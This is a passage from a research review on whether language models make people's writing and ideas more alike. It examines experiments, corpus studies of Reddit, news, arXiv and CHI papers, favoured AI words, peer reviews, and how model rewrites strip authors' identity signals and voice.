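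*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), an earlier review, found a much larger loss of variety, of 0.86 standard deviations, while individual creativity rose by 0.27. It covered 28 studies with 8,214 participants, but only a minority of these, including Doshi and Hauser's, measured variety. Its search ended in May 2025. The later estimate is probably the better guide, because that review looked specifically for studies of homogenisation and found more results. Even so, many of the studies use laboratory tasks, which are usually shorter than real ones and matter less to the people doing them, and averaging the results can't correct for that.

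Most of these experiments also fix when a person contributes. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely varied this timing or checked whether a person's contribution survives what the model does next. Some have begun to study other arrangements. Baumler and colleagues had people revise a machine's draft, and *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) compares one assistant with two.

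### After the model is gone

If sameness comes only from the text and ideas a model supplies, it should disappear when people stop using the model. A greater worry is that people learn to think like it. Nature's *Bland new world* (2026) asks in its subtitle whether AI is making us all think the same.

*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 61 university students over a week. Each day the students listed unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a brick, and suggested new features for a product. Nobody used ChatGPT on the first or last day. On the five days between, 31 students had it and 30 did not. A month after the experiment, both groups listed uses for a sponge, again without ChatGPT. The table gives the average semantic similarity of the uses they listed.

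| Test | Students who never had ChatGPT | Students who had it on days 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, nobody using it | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2 to 6, average | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Day 7, nobody using it | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30, nobody using it | 0.33 | 0.39 |

While they used ChatGPT, the students produced ideas that were more original and useful, but also more alike. If the results are right, once they stopped using it they mostly did no better than the students who had never had it, but their ideas were still somewhat more alike.

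But the evidence for a lasting effect is weak. The gap was larger on day 30 than on day 7, which is odd if a habit was fading, and the day 30 figure rests on a single object. Another measure, the area that ideas covered on a map of meanings, showed no difference between the groups on day 7 but a smaller area for former users on day 30. Sixty-one students can produce thousands of pairs of ideas to compare, but those pairs are much weaker evidence than thousands of students would be. Because the students were listing uses for bricks and sponges, the experiment can't show whether anyone's prose changed.

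In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students wrote a second essay a week later without AI. The second essays of those who had used AI for the first were no more alike than the other students' essays. This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, because the students' first essays hadn't converged either, and one session gives people little time to form a habit. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs of a lasting effect in the few studies that looked for one, but call the evidence preliminary.

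### How each writer can gain while the group loses

A model can improve every text and still make the group's texts less varied, because it may offer many people the same good idea. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* describes a 2024 experiment by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski in which people who used ChatGPT each had more ideas, but the group's ideas were more alike. The explanation was that ChatGPT had proposed similar ideas to different users. Each person could see only their own list, so they couldn't see the similarity.

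Using different assistants may reduce convergence less than people expect. Dolan also describes a study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, who gave the same creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. A typical chatbot did at least as well as the average person, but the chatbots' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

Suppose five writers each send a story to a magazine. Readers would give each writer's own idea 5 points. A model offers all five the same idea, about a map hidden in a violin, which readers would give 6. If readers judge each story separately, any writer who accepts the idea gains a point. But someone who reads the whole issue enjoys each later violin story only half as much as the first.

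| Writers who use the model's idea | Score of each of their stories, read alone | Value of the whole issue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 + 4 × 5 = 26 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 + 3 + 3 × 5 = 24 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 + 4 × 3 = 18 |

The first writer to use the idea improves the issue, but each later writer who uses it makes the issue worse, even though their own story is better for it when read alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which everyone ends up worse off because each person does what is best for themselves.

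The severity of the dilemma depends on whether anyone sees the texts together. An editor who has received four violin stories will probably prefer a fifth writer's own idea, even if it is a little worse, which gives writers a reason to avoid the obvious suggestion. When texts go to different readers, nobody compares them, but those readers may not suffer from the repetition either. Doshi and Hauser measured how alike the stories were, but not whether people grew tired of them. Some of the lost variety may also have come from weak stories that differed because they were confused.

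Writers are badly placed to notice the problem. Mikeda, in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, proposes that regular users put more effort into managing the model and polishing the surface of a text, but get too little support for judging whether an idea is original. This is a theory, not an experimental result, but some findings fit it. Liu and colleagues' students had better ideas to choose from when they used ChatGPT, but were no better at picking out their most creative one. Doshi and Hauser's writers rated their own stories about the same with or without GPT-4, so they apparently didn't notice even the improvement that readers saw.

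## Whether published writing has grown more alike, and what that would cost

In experiments, people who relied heavily on a model usually wrote somewhat more like one another. Any convergence in published writing would affect far more people, but it is harder to study because researchers can't control which writers use AI.

### What a group could lose

Sourati and colleagues argue in a review in Trends in Cognitive Sciences that the public has a stake in varied language. People with different backgrounds write differently partly because they notice different things and connect them in different ways. Groups need that variety because new ideas often come from combining what different people know. If everyone takes their wording from a few models, they may also take their point of view and line of reasoning from them.

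In one example from Sourati and colleagues, Menominee children, who are Native American, often grouped animals that shared a habitat or depended on each other, while European-American children tended to group them by biological category. A team trying to save a lake would benefit from both ways of grouping. The researchers also fear a loop in which people absorb a model's habits and later models learn from what those people write.

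The weakest step in the argument is the inference from wording to reasoning, because either can converge without the other. The children's sorting shows that reasoning varies between cultures, but not that prose style reflects this variation. A fall in stylistic variety would therefore be a reason to check whether ideas had narrowed too, but it wouldn't prove that they had.

Another reply is that print, schools and style guides made language more uniform long before AI, and people understood one another better as a result. In 1490 the printer William Caxton described a merchant who asked an Englishwoman for "eggs". She answered that she spoke no French, because her word for them was "eyren". Few people now wish both words had survived. Sourati and colleagues accept that earlier communication technologies reduced variation while helping people share knowledge. But they argue that those tools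 mostly affected particular tasks, whereas models affect language, perspective and reasoning together.

History only partly supports the reply. Standard spelling did people very little harm, but schools in nineteenth-century Wales did considerably more when they punished children for speaking Welsh. Whether a loss of variety is worth accepting depends on what disappears and what people gain in return.

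### Reddit stories, local news and research abstracts

The study that Sourati and colleagues published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026 is the most direct test of whether published texts have converged. The evidence from published texts is less clear-cut than the statement in Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that models "are making writing styles more similar".

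The researchers collected 318,490 stories from a Reddit forum where people respond to writing prompts, and 379,583 articles from Patch, a network of local American news sites. They also collected 80,238 computer vision and computational linguistics abstracts from arXiv, where researchers post papers, often before a journal publishes them. The Reddit and arXiv texts run from January 2018 to November 2024. The Patch articles start in the same month but stop in November 2023, only a year after ChatGPT's release.

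For each month, the study calculated how much the texts varied in five features and averaged the results. Four features describe vocabulary, such as the number of words a text uses only once, and the fifth measures the distance between grammatically linked words. The results therefore concern vocabulary much more than tone, humour or structure. Several features also depend on text length, so their variance could fall simply because texts became more similar in length.

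To test for a break at ChatGPT's release, the researchers fitted this equation to the monthly figures:

variance = a + b × time + c × after + d × time since release

"After" is 0 before the release and 1 from then on, and "time since release" stays at 0 until the release. The trend before the release is b, any sudden jump is c, and the trend afterwards is b + d. The table gives the trends in ten-thousandths of the study's units. A negative trend means the texts were becoming more alike.

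| Texts | Trend before release | Sudden change at release | Trend after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | −8 | None detected | −22 |
| Reddit stories | −2, possibly chance | None detected | −23 |
| Patch articles | +3 | Large drop | −19 |

The abstracts were already converging before ChatGPT's release, and afterwards they converged almost three times as fast. Something other than ChatGPT must have caused the earlier convergence, and it may have contributed to the later convergence too. The result is clearest for the Reddit stories, which had no definite trend before the release and grew more alike afterwards.

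The results from Patch are more puzzling. In their discussion, Sourati and colleagues describe both a sharp drop at the release and a lasting decline, but only Patch had the sharp drop. Thousands of people write for Patch, and it is hard to see how enough of them could have changed their habits so quickly. A change in which articles the site published, or in who wrote them, seems at least as likely. The later decline at Patch was barely statistically significant.

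The researchers also used a Granger test, which checks whether one series of figures helps to predict another. They predicted changes in variance from the variance in earlier months, then checked whether the predictions improved when they added the share of texts from those months that a detector had classed as AI-written. A positive result doesn't prove that AI caused the change, since one thing can predict another without causing it, as Christmas card sales predict Christmas.

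Including data on AI use improved the predictions for arXiv, using the previous five months, and for Reddit, using the previous 20, but didn't clearly improve them for Patch. Sourati and colleagues interpret the longer period for Reddit as a sign that its users adopted AI more gradually. But the test used all 20 months together, so it can't show that the effect took 20 months to arrive. Including so many months also means that the Reddit equation has 41 unknown numbers to estimate from only 62 months of data, so it could easily fit patterns that arose by chance.

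The Patch equation has the same number of unknowns but uses only 49 months of data, most of them from before ChatGPT, so the test could have missed a real effect. Sourati and colleagues suggest that editorial standards may have protected Patch from AI's influence. But they chose the site partly because it regulates its writers less than larger news organisations do.

AI remains a plausible cause of some of the convergence, especially since models usually reduced the variance when asked to rewrite older texts. The case is fairly good for Reddit, weaker for arXiv and weakest for Patch.

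### Richer vocabulary in each text

*Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) compared English online news from 2018 and 2024 and found no narrowing of vocabulary. Words typical of AI had become more common, but two of the study's three measures of lexical diversity barely changed. The third, which estimates how far a text runs before its vocabulary starts to repeat, went up.

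The same measure rose at CHI, the conference on human-computer interaction. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* covers the full text of 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026. The measure was 18.9% higher for the 2024 to 2026 conferences than for those of 2021 to 2023, and sentence length varied within papers as much as before. The researchers conclude that their results contradict the claim that models reduce linguistic diversity.

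That conclusion goes too far, because these measures describe the variety within one text, while Sourati and colleagues measured the differences between texts. Suppose three writers use 50, 60 and 70 different words in every hundred, and a year later all three use 75. Each has a richer vocabulary, but they no longer differ on this measure. Something like this may have happened in the collections Sourati and colleagues studied, where the average of the complexity features rose after ChatGPT's release while their variance fell.

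The CHI study includes one direct test of convergence. The researchers drew 25 papers from each year, cut them to their first 2,000 words, and counted the four-word sequences that appeared in at least two papers. They repeated this with 60 random draws. Between 2009 and 2020, about 0.37% to 0.41% of the distinct sequences were shared. The figure rose to 0.42–0.45% between 2021 and 2025, then returned to 0.39% in 2026.

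The rise is small, and its timing doesn't fit ChatGPT as the cause. Authors submitted their papers for the 2021 conference in September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. The fall in 2026 is also odd if AI was driving the trend, because more authors were probably using it by then. An earlier version of the count wrongly suggested that shared phrasing was declining, partly because it included the publisher's standard permission notice along with the authors' prose. The notice appeared in 20 of the 25 papers drawn for 2020 but in only 6% of the 2019 papers.

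CHI papers have changed in other ways. Their words have grown longer, and their score on a standard scale of reading ease, where lower means harder, fell from 32.3 in 2020 to 18.6 in 2026. It fell 5 points in the last year alone, more than it did between 1982 and 2020. A program could also estimate whether a paper appeared before or after 2024 from small grammatical words such as "of" and "across". It scored 0.864, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.581 when the dividing year was 2014. These changes don't necessarily mean that the papers have grown more alike, because they could all become denser and still differ from one another as much as before.

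The researchers think AI sped up a change that had already begun, but they can't fully separate AI's effects from those of the conference's 2021 switch from a page limit to a word limit.

The choice of texts matters as much as the choice of measure. Trott, in *Language models and language change*, points out that members of one online forum may share interests and ways of writing before any of them uses AI. A study of a single conference could also miss convergence between fields. CHI authors could start to write more like biologists and economists without becoming more like one another.

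Trott also describes the opposite possibility, the "nova hypothesis", in which assistants adapt so closely to their users that everyone develops a private dialect. People would then rely on their assistants to translate between them. Trott finds that most research so far supports convergence.

### Favoured words

A more familiar kind of evidence is the spread of words that models use more often than people do. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, identified such words by giving a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the first half of news sentences from 2020 and 2021, and having it write the rest. In 100,000 English sentences, forms of "emphasize" appeared near the start of 16 of the original endings and 5,180 of the model's. Juzek scored each word by a formula that, with equal numbers of endings, amounts to

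score = log((model count + ½) / (human count + ½))

which gives about 5.75 for "emphasize". The added halves prevent division by zero for words such as "additionally", which the model used 421 times and the human writers never used.

Juzek then counted the 20 highest-scoring words for each language in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages, with an average change of +15.1%. The increase was 25.5% in English and 70.8% in German. Comparison words, which people and the model had used about equally often, became 4.5% less common. When Juzek counted the top 50 words instead of the top 20, the average increase fell to 9.9%, so the change is strongest in a small part of the vocabulary.

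The model favoured words with similar meanings across the languages. Verbs meaning "emphasise" or "highlight" were among its favourites in 24 of them. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) offers a possible reason. If models acquire these preferences during preference tuning, mostly from English examples, their favourite words in other languages should often be translations of their English favourites.

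But Juzek says this doesn't mean the languages are becoming more similar. The favoured words became less common in eight languages, including Korean, Japanese and Persian. The mix of news sites in the collection also changed from year to year, and Juzek couldn't correct for this.

Words that ChatGPT favours have also spread to speech, where people can't paste them in. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for these words in podcasts, and have since extended the research to April 2026. They selected 824,634 episodes of unscripted conversation. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined the figures for words ChatGPT doesn't favour, weighted to match the use of "delve" before ChatGPT's release.

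In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above that estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release. Its use fell to 15% below the estimate after the word had become a well-known sign of AI. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common. Sports podcasts showed no rise in "delve".

Yakura and colleagues also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two possible words for a thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%, and only 15 people had noticed the pattern. This shows that people can pick up a model's words without meaning to, but not how long the habit lasts. People also pick up words from human partners to a similar degree.

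None of this establishes a fall in diversity, because a rare word can add variety as it spreads. Suppose writers choose only between "explore" and "delve", and a share p of them choose "delve". The chance that two random writers choose the same word is

p² + (1 − p)²

| Share who write "delve" | Chance that two writers choose the same word |
|---|---|
| 2% | 96% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% |

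If the share of writers who use "delve" rises from 2% to 10%, writers become less alike in this choice. They start to converge only when more than half of them use it. Most of the words ChatGPT favours are still rare. "Delve" peaked in CHI papers in 2024, at 0.64 uses per 10,000 words. Yakura and colleagues found no matching decline in the words that ChatGPT avoids, so speakers seem to have added its favourites without giving up much else.

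However, the calculation covers one choice at a time, so it can't show whether the same people are adopting several new words. If the same people adopt "delve", "intricate" and "showcase" together, they become more like one another even though the community as a whole uses a wider range of words.

A drop in the use of a word that AI favours is equally hard to interpret. By 2026 "delve" was back to 0.06 uses per 10,000 words at CHI, about the same as in 2022, while "underscore" had increased tenfold. The CHI researchers think newer models stopped producing some of the best-known AI words while authors kept using AI. Counting "delve" alone would have suggested that they had stopped.

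### What detectors and trends can't show

Sourati and colleagues estimated AI use with Binoculars, a program that classes a text as machine-written if a language model finds it unusually predictable. In tests it caught more than 95% of AI texts and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of human ones. Even with that accuracy, many of its detections can be wrong when few texts are machine-written. If 20 of 1,000 abstracts come from a model, a program with rates of 95% and 1% will flag 19 of them and about 10 human abstracts, so about a third of its detections will be wrong. If 300 come from a model, it will flag 285 of them and only 7 human abstracts. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the first months after ChatGPT's release.

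Texts that people and models write together are a bigger difficulty, because researchers have not yet systematically tested how Binoculars classifies them. It may miss a light AI edit that has still changed the writer's style. It may also flag the work of someone who has picked up a model's habits from reading, so the number of flagged texts could rise even if nobody new had started using AI. That number also would not measure variety, since a thousand machine-written stories could differ from one another more than a thousand human ones do.

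A trend over time may also reflect changes unrelated to AI. CHI published 637 papers in 2022 and 1,703 in 2026, and many of the additional authors may write differently from earlier ones.

Researchers can guard against some of these mistakes by repeating their tests on dates when nothing important happened. Yakura and colleagues tried 28 earlier starting dates and found no comparable rise in the words ChatGPT favours most. A slow, long-running trend is therefore an unlikely explanation, but some other change around the time of ChatGPT's release could still be responsible. A more convincing study would follow the same writers for years, including some who never used AI, and check whether only the AI users converged.

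### Peer reviews

Academic conferences ask several people to review the same paper so that one may notice what another missed. Reviews are therefore a good place to look for the loss of variety that Sourati and colleagues fear.

The AI detector Pangram classed 21% of the 75,000 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, as AI-generated. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* compares about 9,000 pairs of reviews. Each pair has two reviews of the same paper, one that Pangram attributed to a person and one to a model, so the quality of the papers can't explain the differences between the reviews.

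The human reviewers were 32% more likely to praise a paper's clarity and 58% more likely to criticise it. The AI reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility, meaning whether other researchers could repeat the work, and 84% more likely to discuss whether a method would work at a larger scale. They also gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13, a difference of 0.3 that the study's abstract describes as a full point.

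Some of the difference may come from the reviewers, since people who have a language model write their reviews may be busier, or less expert in the subject, than those who write their own. A language model also sorted the comments into categories, and it may have recognised some kinds of comment more easily when another model had written them. Still, these results are more relevant to Sourati and colleagues' concern than any word count, because they describe what reviewers pay attention to.

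One AI review might even help a conference by raising a question about reproducibility that three human reviewers had overlooked. The danger grows when several reviews of a paper come from similar models. If each paper had four reviewers and each review independently had a 21% chance of being AI-generated, about 20% of papers would receive at least two AI reviews. Those papers might get much the same opinion twice. Researchers would have to check how often that happens by testing whether two AI reviews of a paper agree more than two human reviews do, because the comparison of averages doesn't measure this.

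## How much of the writer survives an edit

Published texts rarely come with their earlier drafts, so researchers usually can't tell what an assistant changed. When they have both versions, they can easily count the changes. Judging which changes were a loss to the writer is harder, because people ask for an edit when they want the text to change. Most writers, for example, are glad to have a misspelling corrected, even though the correction removes a trace of them.

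Some people write a draft and have a model improve it, while others get a draft from a model and rework it themselves.

### Polishing by a model

Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. They tried twelve short instructions, such as rephrasing a text or making it clearer, more concise or more formal, and compared how much the texts varied in complexity before and after. They report statistically significant reductions in variance of 21% to 50%, although their figures also include one of about 18%. The largest reduction came when Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories, halving their variance.

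When the researchers asked Llama 3 to improve the abstracts' grammar and syntax, the variance instead rose by about 23%, so polishing doesn't always make texts more uniform. But they also invited the model to make any other revisions the text needed.

Those three models are now old, but newer ones also make texts more uniform. For *Voice Under Revision* (2026), van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, from Reddit, interviews and written recollections. When asked to improve the stories, all three models moved each of 13 features of style in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31%, with one person's "I can't stop crying" becoming "I cannot stop crying". First-person pronouns fell by 9%, commas rose by two thirds, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. The rewrites also had fewer words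 like "because" and more abstract nouns, and their narrators more often looked back on events from a distance.

Asking the models to "rewrite" a story rather than improve it made little difference. Asking them to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone reduced the average size of the changes by 32%. The increases in emotional words and word length shrank by about 55%, but the loss of first-person pronouns and small grammatical words shrank by only 10% to 15%.

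A model asked to preserve a writer's voice sometimes invents a new one. In one story, the narrator messages a stranger whose screen name is "disgusting trash", explaining that they like to keep everyone around them happy. Claude's version gives the narrator a deep, almost instinctive need to see that other people are all right, and ends with a reflection on a quiet kind of happiness. This version sounds more personal than the original, but its personality comes mostly from Claude.

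Van Nuenen also tested whether a program could match each rewrite to its original by style alone. It succeeded for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% for guessing. These low figures are hard to interpret. Because the test used one story per author, it couldn't measure how often the program would match two unedited stories by the same person, and stories this short may not contain enough evidence of a writer's style.

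### Clues to who is writing

A text often contains identity signals, features from which someone could infer the author's age, politics or personality. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to guess such traits from original writing, then tested them on versions that language models had rewritten. The originals were speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, 2,348 student essays, Facebook posts, and reactions to news stories. The measures of personality, moral values and empathy came from questionnaires.

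The table gives the programs' F1 scores. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a group's members that a program finds with how often it is right when it assigns someone to that group. The last column, calculated from the other three, is the share of the programs' advantage over random guessing that disappeared.

| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text | Random guessing | Advantage lost |
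|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The scores fell by less than 0.1, but the programs hadn't been much better than guessing to begin with. Rewriting removed about a third to a half of their advantage over guessing for most traits, and nearly all of it for age.

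The new mistakes were also skewed. After rewriting, the programs more often classified authors as older, as male and as Democrats, and rated them as more agreeable and more concerned with morality, but less extraverted and less empathetic. The researchers describe the political shift as a move towards liberal writers, but the speeches run from the 1870s to the 2010s, and a Democrat in 1880 was not usually a liberal in today's sense. The programs may partly have learned how politicians spoke in different periods.

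A lower score doesn't prove that the information is gone, either. The programs learned from the original texts, so they may have missed clues that the models changed but didn't remove. If a model always replaced "mum" with "mother", a program that relied on "mum" would fail, but one trained on the edited texts might learn to use "mother" instead.

The researchers therefore also checked whether certain kinds of words still correlated with certain traits after rewriting. In the original speeches, men used fewer negative emotional words than women, by a quarter of a standard deviation. Rewriting reduced the difference to less than a tenth. It also shrank the link between age and words about the future by more than half, and long words no longer reliably indicated openness to experience. But neurotic people still used more negative emotional words, and people who valued moral purity still used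 more religious words.

Some of the cues that the study counts as lost hardly changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns went from 0.064 to 0.055, and the one between loyalty and words about friends went from 0.075 to 0.060. Both lost statistical significance, but changes this small could easily be due to chance. Even the original correlations were too weak to judge an individual by.

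Sourati and colleagues accept that losing these signals may protect people from surveillance and discrimination, although it also makes writing less useful to psychologists and doctors. A 58-year-old job applicant may be happy for her cover letter to stop revealing her age, but an edit that makes a 25-year-old sound her age gives him no advantage.

### Native-language signals

A first language leaves traces even in fluent academic English. For example, writers whose first language has no articles tend to use "the" less often. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained programs to sort research abstracts into eight first-language groups, counting British and American English separately. They tested the programs on 1,200 abstracts about language processing. The more accurate program had these average F1 scores.

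| Publication years | Published abstracts | After GPT-4o rewrote them |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | 0.726 | 0.462 |
| 2016 to 2022 | 0.637 | 0.436 |
| 2023 to 2025 | 0.620 | 0.396 |

Most of the decline in published abstracts came before researchers had ChatGPT, and the small drop afterward could be chance. Utami and Sasano suggest that machine translation, which improved greatly around 2016, had already started to remove the traces. But rewriting the abstracts with GPT-4o lowered the scores much more than they had fallen over time. They call this an upper bound because GPT-4o rewrote every abstract, while real authors use such tools selectively or not at all.

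The effect differed between groups. The program recognised 56% of the oldest British abstracts before GPT-4o rewrote them and 11% afterwards. It also labelled more of the rewritten texts as American. In the published abstracts, Chinese authors were about as easy to recognise after 2022 as before 2016. Utami and Sasano speculate that many Chinese authors use Chinese models, which may change English differently. Utami and Sasano inferred each author's language from names and workplaces, so their labels are less certain than answers to a questionnaire would be.

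A Japanese researcher may be pleased if reviewers can no longer tell that English is her second language, but a British researcher who asks for a proofread has less reason to want to sound American.

### The same essays, revised by students and by models

These studies compare a person's text with a model's version of it, but they can't show what the person would have changed without the model. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* addresses this with essays from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Eighty-six university students wrote newspaper-style opinion pieces about self-driving cars, then revised them after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers later gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku and asked for five kinds of revision: a general one, a minimal one, a grammar correction, a completion and an expansion.

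The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of each part of speech, such as nouns or pronouns, by less than 5%. In their general revisions, the models used 57% to 90% more adjectives and 40% to 60% fewer pronouns. The researchers also scored how far each revision's vocabulary had moved from the draft's, from 0 (identical word frequencies) to 1 (no words in common). Most students scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while Claude, which changed the essays least of the three models, averaged 0.476.

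On a map that places essays by meaning, the students' revisions moved their essays short distances in different directions. The models' revisions moved the essays further, nearly all in the same direction, into an area where no student's essay had been. The researchers call this homogenisation, but essays can move in the same direction without becoming more alike.

The comparison shows only what the students did, and a small revision is not always a good one. Some students may have ignored useful comments because they were tired or had other work, and many teachers wish students would revise more.

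The wording of the instructions matters too. The prompt for a "minimal" edit was actually an instruction to rewrite the essay and keep it to a similar length, so it's unsurprising that the models changed a lot. The grammar prompt was a better test of restraint because it was only for a revision "for grammar". But in the main comparison, the models also received the expert's comments, some of which were about evidence and reasoning. Without the comments, their grammar edits were much lighter. On one measure, Gemini and GPT-5 mini shifted the meaning only about a third as much.

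Even a grammar edit can seriously distort a writer's meaning. One student argued that the advantages of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the drawbacks, so America might not be ready for them. When the researchers asked Claude to correct the grammar, it wrote that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, which turned the student's reason for caution into a reason for going ahead. It kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready, but added that this would change once people could introduce the cars efficiently.

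### Whether the meaning was kept

Sourati and colleagues conclude that models preserve meaning while changing style. Their evidence includes the high similarity scores described earlier and a small check in which four of the researchers compared 20 pairs of Reddit texts. Their average rating was 2.97 out of 3, where 3 meant that the two versions had only minor differences. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* concludes that models change the meaning substantially, even when asked only to fix grammar.

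Van Nuenen also found that the meaning survived, using the same embedding program that produced some of the maps in the student essay study. The rewrites had similarity scores of 0.84 to 0.90 against their originals, while random pairs of stories scored 0.22, so by that standard each rewrite clearly told the same story. The student essay study reached the opposite conclusion largely because it compared the models' revisions with the students' own, which is a much stricter standard.

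Both results can be true of one essay. Suppose a student's draft has these similarity scores, which are invented:

| Text compared with the draft | Similarity | Distance (1 − similarity) |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own revision | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| A model's revision | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Another student's essay on the same question | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| An essay about something else | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The model seems to have kept the meaning, since its revision is far closer to the draft than an unrelated essay is. But it also moved the text four times as far as the student did, and 40% of the distance to someone else's essay.

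The kind of text also matters. Van Nuenen's stories describe different events, and a rewritten story about a break-up is still about a break-up. The students all wrote about self-driving cars, so their essays differed mainly in what they argued, which similarity scores often miss. Swapping "drawbacks" and "benefits" would reverse an essay's argument but barely change its score.

The maps, by contrast, can exaggerate a change in meaning. They show only the two directions in which the texts vary most, so a movement that nearly all the models' revisions share will stand out. Embeddings also respond to wording, so a more formal vocabulary might move an essay across the map even if every claim stayed the same. The altered conclusions are better evidence, but the researchers selected them, so the examples don't show how often such changes happen.

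A decisive test would compare the claims in a draft before and after editing. Before the edit, each writer would list the draft's main claims and say how confident they were in each. Readers who didn't know who had edited which version would then mark every claim as intact, missing, stronger, weaker or reversed, and note any new ones. Two readers would mark each version, to show how much of the apparent change was only disagreement between them. Human copy-editors would need to edit the same drafts under the same instructions, because they sometimes change claims too. The writers would then say which changes they accepted.

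The results should list the changes instead of averaging them. An edit that kept nine of ten claims but reversed the conclusion would score 90%, and the writer would refuse to sign it.

### When a person edits the model's draft

Baumler and colleagues studied the opposite order, post-editing, in which a person revises a machine-written draft. Their participants chose six kinds of text in which they wanted to sound like themselves, such as wedding vows, apologies or letters of condolence. They wrote two alone. For the others, they listed some details, received a draft of about 150 words from OpenAI's o4-mini, and edited it for at least two minutes. The analysis covers 81 people and leaves out anyone who never edited a draft.

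The researchers compared the texts with style embeddings and reported the differences as Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages, divided by the standard deviation of the scores (the square root of their variance), with a small correction for sample size:

g = (mean₁ − mean₂) / s × (1 − 3 / (4N − 9))

In this formula, s is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups and N is the total number of scores. With several hundred texts, the correction has little effect. In the tasks where people cared most about style, editing raised a draft's similarity to the person's own writing from about 0.51 to 0.56. If the standard deviation is 0.1, that increase of 0.055 gives a g of 0.55, the value the study reports across all tasks. If the scores also follow a normal curve, the average edited draft is closer to its editor's style than about 71% of unedited drafts.

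Editing also made the drafts less like model text (g = −0.41), but they were still much closer to it than to the person's own writing (g = −1.43). For the same high-priority tasks, their similarity to model text fell only from 0.73 to 0.69. The gap between that similarity and their similarity to the person's own writing shrank by about two fifths, from 0.22 to 0.13.

One participant heavily edited a model's apology for shouting at a friend in a restaurant. The draft was a tidy account of stress and regret. The participant switched to British spelling, added "(wrongly)" to the explanation, and admitted to "causing a bit of a scene in the restaurant to put it mildly!" These edits made the letter much more like the participant's other writing. Another participant changed only a few words of the model's wedding vows, replacing "My love" with "My soon to be husband" but keeping the promises and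 memories. By the researchers' measure, the edited vows were slightly less like that person's style than the draft was.

People edited in their own ways but tended to leave the same things in. Editing moved a draft towards the person's own style more than towards other participants' styles, so people weren't just making the text sound generally human. Yet each edited draft was closer to other people's edited drafts than to its editor's unaided writing. The edited texts were less uniform than the model's drafts but considerably more uniform than what people wrote alone (g = 1.42).

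The edits help explain this. Participants used five times as many contractions as the model had, but they removed only 23% of its em dashes. They almost never removed words such as "exploring" and "guiding", which were common in the model's drafts and nearly absent from what they wrote on their own.

### The metric's verdict and the author's

The participants, however, rated the edited drafts as representing their style just as well as the texts they had written alone (a difference of g = 0.01). Afterwards, 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to edit a model's draft for this kind of writing, while 20 would rather write alone.

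There are good reasons to trust them over the metric. Baumler and colleagues tested it by using it to match one unaided text to another by the same person from among 81 candidates. The match was right 45% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance, but that still means it was wrong more often than right. The researchers also had only two unaided texts from each person, written for different tasks from the ones they edited. Someone who writes a formal eulogy and a silly birthday message may sound quite different in the two.

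The metric also counts things a writer might not want to keep. One participant added a passage containing the typo "anotjer" and two commas with no space after them. The passage raised the text's similarity to the participant's own writing from 0.57 to 0.80, but when the researchers corrected the typo and the spacing, the similarity fell to 0.70. The missing spaces were a habit, because this person never put a space after a comma in their unaided writing. A writer could reasonably call that habit part of their style or a mistake they would like fixed.

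But the participants had reasons to be generous. They had supplied the details in the draft, and may have recognised themselves in the facts and overlooked the phrasing. The details were also invented and nobody would receive the messages, so they had less reason to fix a dull sentence. Their ratings did correlate with the metric, but only weakly (0.24). People don't always claim a model's prose as their own. The heavy users in the essay experiment described earlier said the results weren't in their voice. Making some changes by hand may be enough to make a text feel like one's own.

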